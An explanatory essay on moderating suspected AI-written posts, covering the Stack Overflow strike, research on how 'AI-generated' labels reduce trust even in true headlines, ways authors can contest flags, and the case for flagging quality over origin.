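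On June 5, many moderators and other volunteers went on strike. They objected that the company had overruled them without consultation and that the order would let bad answers pile up. The strike ended in August with the ban on AI answers still in place. Under a negotiated agreement, moderators could again act on AI content, using agreed kinds of evidence.

The two sides put different values on H and M. For the company, a false suspension meant a lost contributor, while for the volunteers, a missed AI answer meant a reader with broken code and a page that someone would have to repair. They also disagreed about how accurate the moderators were, and neither could prove its case without a set of posts of known origin. The agreement on evidence dealt with accuracy but not with how much each error should count.

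A ban can harm a site even when moderators identify AI text correctly. Lloyd and colleagues cite research that found fewer and lower-quality questions and answers after Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, banned generative AI. Other research they cite found that ChatGPT's release drew people and questions away from the network, so it is unclear how much of the decline the ban caused.

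### What a label does to readers

A label changes how people read a text even when the label is wrong. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them.

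Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", and the label lowered their belief in headlines only a third as much as a "false" label did. But it lowered belief in true headlines as well, so it did not help readers separate accurate news from inaccurate news. If an honest author's true statement gets the label by mistake, some readers will believe it less.

Altay and Gilardi attribute the effect to participants' assumption that a labeled text was written entirely by AI, without human supervision. A partly correct label therefore harms a person who had a chatbot tidy their grammar, because readers assume the chatbot wrote everything. More precise labels should reduce the harm, whether they describe how AI was used ("the author used AI to edit this") or state the strength of the evidence, as the Chinese rules do by separating confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. The study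 tested headlines, which are short and come from news outlets, so the effect on a personal post by someone the reader knows could be larger or smaller.

Readers also act on labels from detection tools they run themselves. Bloomberg describes James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester who browses LinkedIn with such a tool and says of the posts it flags, "I definitely won't even open and read those". On Substack, readers can scan posts and comments with Pangram's detector, according to Rogelberg. When a reader skips a flagged post, the decision depends on whatever threshold the software uses, and the author can't appeal it and probably never learns of it.

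### How an author can answer

Four kinds of reply are common: showing drafts, pointing to earlier writing, answering questions about the text and appealing to a person.

A draft history shows when words appeared and who typed them. If an essay grew over three evenings, with false starts and moved paragraphs, the author probably wrote it. But someone can retype a chatbot's answer by hand and add a few corrections, and people who dictate, draft on paper or type straight into a comment box may have no history at all. A history can also expose abandoned thoughts, working hours and other people's contributions. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that sites could show moderators how long someone spent editing a post, though they note the privacy implications. Letting only the author release that figure would expose less than sharing a full draft history.

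Earlier writing can show that a suspicious style is the author's own, but it can't show that the author wrote the flagged text without a chatbot. Newcomers and young writers have little earlier work to show, and people whose written English has improved may look guilty because of the change. Anyone who uses a pseudonym may have to connect it to their real name. Even if they don't, the posts they share may reveal who they are, because current models can often identify the author of a text.

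Questions about the text test whether the author understands it. Someone who posted a chatbot's argument without reading it will struggle to explain it, but someone who read it carefully will not, and a real author may have forgotten the details. Answering questions is a better reply to complaints that AI supplied the ideas than to complaints about wording. A live call is hard on people who are deaf, anxious or less fluent in speech than in writing, and it reveals a voice and perhaps a face. Written questions are easier for them, but the author could give the questions to a chatbot. Like the livestreamed drawing contests, a new piece written under observation tests skill but can't show who made the earlier work.

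The last option is an appeal to a person, without which no one would weigh the other evidence. The reviewer should not be the moderator who made the decision and should know exactly what the complaint was. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires a site that restricts a post for breaking its terms to tell the author why, even if it only demotes the post. All but the smallest platforms must also offer a complaints process that does not rely on software alone. These rules may not cover a post that ranks lower only because a model predicts little interest in it.

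#### How lenient an appeal should be

Suppose a site removes posts at the 95% threshold, so people wrote five of every 100 posts it removes. Suppose also that four of those five authors can produce convincing drafts, and that a tenth of the 95 people who posted AI text can fake them. If the site accepts drafts as proof of human authorship, it restores four human posts and nine or ten AI ones.

Most of the successful appeals are then dishonest, but the site should still accept them if it considers punishing a person 20 times as bad as missing an AI post. On that scale, restoring four honest authors avoids a harm of 80, while restoring the AI posts adds a harm of about 10. Once an author produces drafts, the probability that AI wrote the post falls from 95% to 70%, well below the threshold for removal.

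The fifth honest author, who has no drafts, ends up looking guiltier, because about 99% of the 86 or so posts whose authors fail to produce drafts are AI-made. If a site accepts only one kind of proof, the remaining errors fall on people who can't supply it. Accepting any one of several kinds reduces the number of people who can't supply proof, but it also gives dishonest authors more ways to pass.

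Posts get most of their attention early, so an author who wins an appeal after three days has already lost most of the post's potential readers. When a decision isn't urgent, a site can ask the author about the post before acting. If one account is posting too much for the site to wait, the site can limit how often the account posts while a person reviews the case.

### Flagging quality instead of origin

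A site could avoid most of these problems by asking readers whether a post is false, repetitive or empty, not who wrote it. Better generators don't weaken this rule, because whether a claim is false doesn't depend on who wrote it. The rule should also spare formal writers and non-native speakers the accusation that they lied about authorship, which is the hardest kind to answer. Altay and Gilardi's results also support it, because they show that an origin label lowers belief in true statements as well as false ones.

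This approach suits false content best, because the reader and the author can each cite a source and a moderator can compare them. Quality is much harder to judge. The three professional editors in the study by Shaib and colleagues barely agreed on which texts were slop, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Srinivasan conceding that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes". An author can at least show drafts when accused of using AI, but can only disagree when accused of writing something empty. Quality flags are therefore better suited to ranking posts than to punishing authors.

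Quality rules also don't cover what some communities want. Ten of the moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed said AI content went against their community's purpose of sharing things people had made. One from r/explainlikeimfive objected even to accurate AI explanations, because the site exists for people to write "in their own words". On r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing stories, even a good story by a chatbot defeats the purpose. Whether a post is true can also depend on who wrote it. A chatbot's account of surviving cancer may be moving and well written, but the experience never happened.

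Volume is another argument for rules based on a post's origin. If anyone can generate 50 passable answers in an hour, moderators who have to refute each one on its merits will fall behind, as Stack Overflow's volunteers feared. Limiting how much new accounts can post reduces the volume without requiring anyone to judge authorship, but it also slows down prolific human newcomers.

For a general site, I expect flags for poor quality and inaccuracy to cover most cases, with a separate button for each so that moderators know what a reader is complaining about.

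Communities built around human work also have good reason to keep an origin rule, but they need to say how much AI help it forbids. One moderator of r/AskHistorians would accept an answer that an expert wrote in German and translated with ChatGPT, since the knowledge is the expert's own. The moderator from r/WritingPrompts would ban any use of AI. A detector could give the same score to a post that one community allows and a post that the other bans, so authors need to know the community's rule to tell whether they broke it.
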